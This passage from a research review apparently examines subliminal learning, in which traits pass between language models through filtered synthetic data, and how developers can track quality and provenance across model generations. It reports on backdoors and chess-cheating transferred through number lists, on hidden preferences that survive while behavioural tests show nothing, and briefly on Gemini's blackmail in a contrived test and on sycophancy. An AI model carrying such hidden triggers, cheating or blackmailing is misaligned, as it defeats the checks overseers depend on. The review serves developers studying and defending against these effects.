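A simpler measure, how strongly the teacher holds the preference, may do as well. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar correlation in other models, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference. Even this strength is an incomplete guide. In another experiment, they trained teachers on documents that stated a preference. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about as biased, but their students learned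 much less of the preference.

A student may also learn a different preference from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, took 30 possible answers in each category, such as colors or animals, and measured how much each answer's log-probability rose after a student trained on one teacher's output. Training on the output of a teacher that favored emerald could raise green more than emerald. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, at least one other answer rose more than the teacher's preferred one. The teacher's preferred answer still rose most in nearly a quarter of cases, well above the roughly 3% expected by chance. But a developer who tested only for the exact trait could miss a closely related one.

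It is also unclear whether students learn a preference or just a tendency to mention something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most experiments can't distinguish the two because they use teachers that like the animal in question. Blank and colleagues mention that a student that has learned to favor cats never names them as its least favorite animal, which is one sign of a real preference.

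### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each large matrix of parameters and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two narrow matrices, and α scales the correction. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

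Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) because the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank. When the teacher model preferred wolves, its students mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Under full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared for every animal.

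The transfer also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the share was 12.9%. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for behavior to pass between models.

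Blank and colleagues also saw no effect from full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they interpret this differently. In their account, any student trained on a steered teacher's output learns the steering vector to some extent, though a fully fine-tuned student learns it too weakly to change its preferences.

Tang and colleagues did get transfer under full fine-tuning, in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They used plain gradient descent, which had failed in Blank and colleagues' experiments, and found that it needed a much higher learning rate than the usual optimizer. Failing to find transfer with one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that it can't occur. Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples per dataset, and full fine-tuning may need more data or a different learning rate.

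In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues tested the other supposed requirement, a shared starting point. They varied the initial random weights, the pretraining data and its order, and the model's size and architecture. Each student trained on numbers from a biased teacher, and a matching control trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control, and how much those students gained.

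| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not strictly require shared weights, shared data or a shared architecture. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights because otherwise they would not connect a given preference to the same shift in the numbers. But the typical gain between unrelated Pythia models was less than a fortieth of the gain within one model, even excluding students that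 showed no clear effect. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The results don't conflict with Cloud and colleagues' proof, which assumes the two models are identical when fine-tuning begins. That is true only in the first row, but the proof doesn't rule out transfer in the other rows. Models that learned from similar text may well have formed some of the same associations between numbers and words. The evidence fits the view that low-rank training and a shared base model make subliminal learning much easier to produce but aren't essential.

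The importance of shared weights and data varies with the model. In OLMo-1B, the median gain was 9.6 points within one model and 2.5 points between models with different weights and data, a much smaller gap than in Pythia. The signal may also differ between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved nothing of the original order. Students of the Pythia models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, compared with only 5% to 36% for students of the OLMo models.

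Transfer between different models was more common with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues removed animal words from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still covered every word in the vocabulary, including "bear", which helps explain the transfer. When they kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and also left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between a smaller and a larger Pythia model. A developer who filters only the text in on-policy distillation therefore still exposes the student to part of the teacher's preference through the probabilities.

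### Traits that are visible in the text

Most synthetic training data is ordinary text, in which a trait can appear openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traits grow stronger when each model trains on its predecessor's output. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that changes nothing when repeated.) The seven traits were a mystical, emotional tone they called "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, contempt for humanity, and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock.

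They first trained a model on examples of one trait. It then answered requests for everyday advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. Each later generation supplied the data for the next in the same way. GPT-4o-mini scored every model from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. A run counted as amplification if

max over j ≥ 4 of [s(M_j) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15

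where s is the score, M_seed is the first model with the trait, and M_j is the model after j further cycles. One high score from the fourth cycle onward was enough, so the definition is fairly generous to amplification.

Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data in each cycle, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the 24-example run was repeated ten times from the same first model with different random seeds, the optimism never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats.

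Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-standing documents, to imitate on a small scale how model-written web pages get into pretraining data. They tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%, met the definition of amplification. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment and the mystical tone both grew when each cycle used 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50 or more.

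When a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. One model reached almost the maximum score for superstitious optimism, but its answers were mostly rows of lucky emojis. No developer would release such a model, so ordinary quality checks would probably catch the most extreme cases. The loss of coherence resembles model collapse, which Roe and colleagues describe as a partial shield against amplification.

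### Preference training that never restarts

Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues switched to direct preference optimization and kept training the same model instead of starting again from the original. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which simulates users who always prefer the newest version. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone increased over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme.

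One likely reason is that each cycle used the model from its own start as the frozen reference copy, which limited how far the model moved in one cycle but not over the whole run. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers and each cycle triples its odds. The share then rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over four cycles. If every cycle instead restarts from the original model, the share is 25% after each one.

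In the experiments, restarting mostly prevented amplification. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, where the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

Continued preference training also did less visible damage. The coherence scores given by GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly high in most runs, although by the fourth cycle sentences had become much shorter and the style repetitive. A developer who relied on a model judge could therefore miss these changes. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying of their settings because the model becomes more biased while still appearing to work.

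The setup assumes that the newest model's answers always win. Human annotators and reward models don't always choose the newest model's answers, but a steady preference for some quality could have a similar effect. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a likely example, since users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them. Llama 3's rounds were closer to the safer arrangement because the Llama Team fine-tuned the pretrained model again in each one.

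### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues combined the two lines of research by following a hidden preference through a long chain of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the teachers, on 90 short examples of a preference for owls. Only these teachers saw text about owls. Each teacher then continued 30,000 lists of numbers, and a filter kept only answers made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on the remaining answers and then wrote the numbers for the next copy, up to the tenth generation.

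To measure the preference, the researchers asked each model to choose an animal, using 20 different prompts three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The teachers mentioned owls every time. Across the three lineages, the share fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the share fell by an average of about 10% of its previous value per step, and the decline slowed toward the end. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the share would eventually reach zero.

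The researchers also measured the preference inside the models. For each teacher, they calculated the average shift in activations from the original Qwen, and combined the shifts of two teachers into a direction v of length one. They then scored the models in the third lineage along it:

score = v · [h(model, q) − h(original, q)]

where q is a question about animals. Using the other two teachers meant that a lineage never helped to build its own measuring stick. At one of the later layers, the tenth generation still had 57.5% of its teacher's score, although it mentioned owls only a fifth as often. The score followed a power law in the generation number k:

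score ∝ k^(−0.11)

Each doubling of the chain's length therefore lowers the score by about 7%. If the trend continued, the hundredth generation would still have about 45% of the teacher's score, but the longest chain anyone has observed is only a tenth of that length.

These figures describe chains that were likely to pass on the preference. Vo and colleagues fixed one of the three random seeds in advance and chose the other two because their teachers' answers passed the filter at high rates. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, the share of number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. When few lists passed, the student had little to learn from. In a separate lineage whose teacher mostly answered with text instead of numbers, the preference disappeared.

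### When a model stops showing the trait

All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. The internal score stayed positive on every question in all three lineages, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' level, compared with zero in the lineage where the preference had died out. The most likely explanation is that the students had learned to express the preference only when the prompt was present, as in Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment.

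The researchers tested whether the remaining signal could still affect behavior. They took the shift in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original Qwen, and added it to the original model. Without the system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even though the students themselves never did. Shifts from two control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The added shift was very large, about 93% of the usual size of the activations at that layer, so the students would not necessarily start mentioning owls on their own. But a behavioral test under one prompt isn't enough to establish that a trait is gone.

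A developer searching for an unknown problem can't readily use the internal probe instead, because it requires the original teachers and knowledge of which trait to look for, and the developer has neither. When Vo and colleagues built a direction from the original Qwen's response to prompts about owls, the reading was no longer distinguishable from zero in two of the three lineages by the tenth generation. A decoy direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings, so a positive reading alone doesn't identify a trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that avoids some of these problems. It identifies the trait from the LoRA correction, using word meanings from the base model, and needs neither the teacher nor the training data.

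### Harmful traits

Behavior more serious than a liking for owls can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French after a female name. A student based on Qwen3.5-9B acquired the rule from number lists that contained neither names nor French. In another test, a 27-billion-parameter model learned from number lists to cheat in a chess game.

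Transferring these traits took more information than transferring a simple preference. The chess student saw the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at every position in 100,000 lists, and one version of the backdoor experiment used 90,000 lists with the same information. When the backdoor student saw only the numbers the teacher wrote, the researchers used 4.5 million lists. A developer would get much less information from an outside company that sells only text than from a teacher model in its own pipeline.

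Unwanted traits also persist in commercial training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines three traits that Gemini, unlike other models, has after supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The researchers call these traits hereditary. Removing the training examples that displayed them was often surprisingly ineffective. The researchers consider seven possible explanations, so this result isn't direct evidence of subliminal learning, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that deleting visible examples removes a trait.

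The most plausible danger for a developer is that a harmful trait in one model persists in the next in weaker form and appears only under certain prompts. Developers have less reason to expect the trait to grow on its own, at least when each generation starts from a clean base model and learns by imitation. But nobody has followed a harmful trait through ten generations of models trained on filtered numbers, and the experiments on amplification used small datasets and simple one-question prompts.

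No study has followed a trait through a full production pipeline, from pretraining through several kinds of post-training. Such a pipeline mixes human data with output from many models, whereas each student in the ten-generation experiment had a single teacher. Mixing might dilute a hidden trait until it no longer transfers, or strengthen it if several of the teachers descend from the same model.

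## How developers keep control of quality across generations

A developer controls quality if it can tell whether a new model is better than the last one, find out why when it is worse, and fix the cause. Using earlier models to train later ones makes each of these harder. Models from one family may write the training data, pick the best examples and grade the finished model, so an error they share can raise the new model's score. When a new model is worse, the cause may be any of the many teachers, judges and filters used to train it. Replacing a bad judge does not fix the models that have already learned from its choices, or the data those models have since written.

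### Telling whether a new model is better

The most direct safeguard is to have people grade the model's answers to prompts that the developer never trains on. A model that has learned to get high scores from a model judge has no advantage in this test unless people prefer the same kinds of answers. Lambert (2026) puts the price of a human judgement at a dollar or more, so having three people compare two models on 1,000 prompts costs at least $3,000, which is small next to the cost of training a large model.

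A test that compares two models needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from luck. If the models are equally good and each prompt gets one verdict, the share of prompts that one model wins has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. That is 5 points with 100 prompts and 1.6 with 1,000, so a 55% win rate could easily be luck with 100 prompts but is unlikely to be with 1,000. Using the same test to choose between versions also inflates the winner's score. A developer who scores 20 equally good versions on 1,000 prompts and releases the winner should expect it to look about three points better than it is. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the version.

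Judge models from another model family cost less than human judges and guard against a judge favoring models from its own family. But the nine judge models in Kohli's study, which came from seven families, were together worth only about two independent votes. A judge from a rival company may also have been trained using the same earlier models as the model it grades. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained using models from five other companies, which leaves few strong open models with no connection to it.

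Grading answers one at a time can't detect a loss of variety, because each answer may be good while all of them grow more alike. Developers can measure variety separately, for example by counting distinct solutions or checking how well the model predicts human text on minor subjects or in particular dialects. They can also measure the chance of solving a problem at least once in several tries. In Zhou and colleagues' test with flawed programs, this chance fell while first-try accuracy held steady. Measuring it over eight tries takes eight times as much sampling as a single try. More variety is not always better, because a collapsing model can also produce more improbable nonsense.

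### Finding the cause

To trace a fault, a developer needs to have recorded, for each training example, which model and version wrote it, which judge chose it, which filters it passed and which training runs used it. These records are easy to store, but using them takes more work because the developer has to train small test models with some of the data left out. If one of ten teacher models caused the fault, the developer can find it in about four runs by leaving out the data from half of the remaining candidates each time. Without records, the developer can only search the text for visible signs of the fault, and deleting the examples that show them often isn't enough, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini.

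*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of record, which identifies the source passage behind an example rather than the model that wrote it. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote roughly 8,000 question-and-answer examples about 1,500 passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Every example kept a link to its passage through all later steps. The researchers planted faults in about a fifth of the examples, such as claims that contradicted the passage.

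A larger Qwen model then checked whether the passage supported the claims in the answer. It also scored the answer's general quality without seeing the passage, as an ordinary reward model would.

The researchers tested how well such checks recognize faithful answers by running them on 3,507 chatbot replies from FaithDial, a dataset that labels whether each reply is faithful to its source. The table shows F1 scores (higher is better).

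| What the judge used | 14B judge | 27B judge | 35B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| A passage found by searching afterwards | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| General quality only, no passage | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

Having the original passage helped the two larger judges a little, while the smallest did slightly better with search. Judging only general quality worked poorly for identifying faithful replies. The largest judge accepted only 14% of them, and even with the original passage, only 59% of the replies it accepted were faithful. The method of checking mattered more than having the passage, and a checklist raised the 27-billion-parameter judge's score from 0.594 to 0.686. Storing the passages did save time. The smallest judge finished the checklist test in 162 seconds with them and 360 seconds when it had to search.

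Most rejected examples failed only one of the two checks. With the 4-billion-parameter writer and the largest judge, 6.5% of examples failed only the check against the passage, 38.6% failed only the quality check, and 21.6% failed both. A developer who used only a reward model to check quality would have kept the 6.5% that scored well but were not supported by the passage.

The study also compared two ways of dealing with rejected examples. One was to try again, up to five times. The other was to try to repair the example based on how it had failed, by changing the randomness of the sampling, telling the writer to use only the passage, or writing a new question. Answers that failed the quality check got one rewrite in response to the judge's criticism. For the largest writer, 88.5% of examples were eventually accepted with repair, compared with 72.2% with retries.

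Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that the repair method caught 89.3% of the planted faults while retrying caught only 48.7%, but these figures don't seem to measure the same thing. About 20% of the examples had planted faults, and only 11.5% of all examples were still rejected after repair, so at most 58% of the faulty examples were still rejected. The 89.3% probably counts faults caught before the repair. It is unclear how many of those faults the repair fixed and how many it only disguised.

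The checks had little effect on the student model. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each dataset and measured how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. Using both checks raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539 with data from the smallest writer model, and from 0.573 to 0.576 with data from the largest. A better writer helped more than better checking, and the researchers say the differences between filters may be noise. Every writer, judge and student was a Qwen model, so the study can't show whether an unrelated judge would have found other faults.

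### Undoing it

Developers who keep a fixed store of human text and human judgements can fall back on it after discarding model-written data. Keeping it in the training mix also limits how far successive models can drift, at least in simple settings. Storage is cheap, but the facts in the store go out of date, and the newer web text that could update them contains model output. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the older text separate and dating every addition.

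Restarting each generation from a clean base model mostly prevented traits from growing in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but it requires the developer to repeat all of post-training each time. Restarting doesn't help if the data still carry the fault, as with the owl preference that survived ten restarts, or if the fault is in the base model itself. For example, if an earlier model's filter removed most of the text on some subject, the developer has to put that text back and train on it, possibly by repeating part of pretraining. This is only possible if the developer kept the rejected pages.

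### Human data that models wrote

Some of the data that developers pay people to produce also comes from models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. OpenAI's contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's answers, among other tasks, and its projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

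Other contractors review the work and look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits, and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Their instructions forbid AI detection software because it is unreliable. A contractor who edits the model's text and waits a while before submitting it would be hard to catch.

These accounts don't show how common the practice is. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but "tons" is too vague to give a rate, and a count of those caught would leave out everyone who wasn't. A developer could get a better estimate by having some contractors do the same tasks under supervision and comparing the results.

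If a contractor pastes in ChatGPT's opinion of a ChatGPT answer, the developer's records wrongly show the model's judgement of its own output as a human's. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices do less harm because they mostly add noise, which averages out over many judgements. A model's bias is consistent, so collecting more judgements doesn't remove it.

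### One fault over two generations

Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions. It gets 60 right, gives confident wrong answers to 10, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. It therefore guesses confidently on a quarter of the 40 questions it can't answer.

The developer draws two answers to each question, and a model judge picks one for training, always picking a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. The chance that at least one of the two answers is a guess is 1 − 0.75², or 44%, so the next model guesses 44% of the time if it reproduces the chosen answers exactly. A second round with the same judge raises this to 1 − 0.56², or about 68%. The number of right answers stays at 60, because choosing between answers doesn't supply missing facts. In the table, the judge's score counts every confident answer as right.

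| Model | Right | Confidently wrong | Admits it doesn't know | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| First successor | 60 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Second successor | 60 | 27.3 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

A developer who relied on the judge would release both successors as clear improvements.

People could catch the fault before the first successor is trained. If they checked 200 of the chosen answers and 200 random ones, they should find about 35 confident errors among the chosen answers and 20 among the random ones, enough to raise suspicion. A judge model from another family could make the same comparison more cheaply, provided it didn't share the preference.

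The next chance to catch the problem comes when people test the first successor. They would find the same 60 right answers, although the judge's score had risen by 7.5 points. They need to count confident errors separately, because marking answers only as right or wrong would show a lack of progress but miss the harm. If a fifth of the supposedly human grades secretly came from the biased judge, the score would rise from 62 to 63.5 and then 65.5, which would look like slow progress.

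A measure of variety that tracked admissions of ignorance would also change in the first successor, from 30 to 22.5, but the developer couldn't tell from that change whether the model had learned more facts or had learned to bluff.

The developer could not find the fault from records alone, but once someone had noticed it, the developer could use them to identify every answer this judge had chosen, including those the first successor wrote to train the second. The developer could then have a better judge choose again and restart training from the base model, since training on the old choices would teach the same habit again.

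Stored human data could hide the judge's bias. If half of the training answers to the 40 unanswerable questions came from people who always admitted not knowing, confident errors would fall to about 9 in the first successor and 8 in the second. But the bias would be unchanged, and the errors would rise again as soon as the developer used less human data.

### Who may train on a model's output

When a teacher model belongs to another company, the developer also needs permission to train on its output. Meta's Llama 2 license barred people from using the model or its output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the original Llama 3 had a similar restriction. Such restrictions affected how developers selected training data as well as how they generated it, as when NVIDIA left the FineWeb-Edu classifier out of Nemotron-CC.

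With Llama 3.1, Meta began to allow developers to train other models on Llama's output, on the condition that the name of any such model they distribute starts with "Llama". The rule applies even if the new model contains none of Llama's parameters. The name serves as a crude public record of lineage, but it doesn't show how much Llama contributed. If two companies made the same demand, a developer who trained one model on output from both could not comply with both.

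NVIDIA placed fewer limits on Nemotron-4. The model's license (NVIDIA, 2024) does not treat outputs as derivatives of the model or forbid training on them, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of them. NVIDIA's release page, *Nemotron-4 340B*, recommended the models for generating data to train smaller ones. In a newer agreement (NVIDIA, 2026), the company also claims no ownership of outputs.

Closed providers have taken a position closer to Llama 2's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models. These terms bind the customer who generated the text, but are much harder to apply to a developer who later collects it from the web. DeepSeek says it collected answers from OpenAI's models this way.

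### What developers disclose

A company that trains on the output of another company's model usually can't see that model's training records. In the European Union, it can at least consult a public summary of the training content, which the AI Act requires for every general-purpose model placed on the EU market since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data, which covers training directly on another model's output, including distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Developers must name the generating models that are on the market, link to those models' summaries where they exist, and give information about any other models they used. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these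 rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In principle, a reader could trace a model back through the earlier models that helped train it. But the section excludes models used to clean or enrich data, so it would probably not cover the use of Llama 2 to filter Llama 3's training data. Developers also don't have to state how much of the data each model wrote.

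OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. It also mentions, without naming them, specialized internal models and third-party models that generated data for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. This confirms that OpenAI uses earlier releases to help train later ones, but not how much they contribute. Tracing the data further back is hard because OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol or Terra.

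Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists only types of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, in the space for model names. It adds that some of the data came from unreleased Anthropic models.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in a January 2026 search, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries of training content and judged that another 46 models needed one but didn't have it. The Lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Pleias received the top grades, A+ on both measures, for Baguettotron and a related model.

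These grades cover the whole document, so a good one doesn't guarantee detail about synthetic data. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, received a B+ and an A+. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that the institute used synthetic data but doesn't name any model that wrote it. The institute publishes its datasets and much of its code, so outsiders can investigate for themselves. They would need to, because the template has developers list public datasets separately from synthetic data, even when models wrote part of them. The Apertus summary lists an updated version of Nemotron-CC there as filtered web data, without mentioning that a model wrote a large share of the original.
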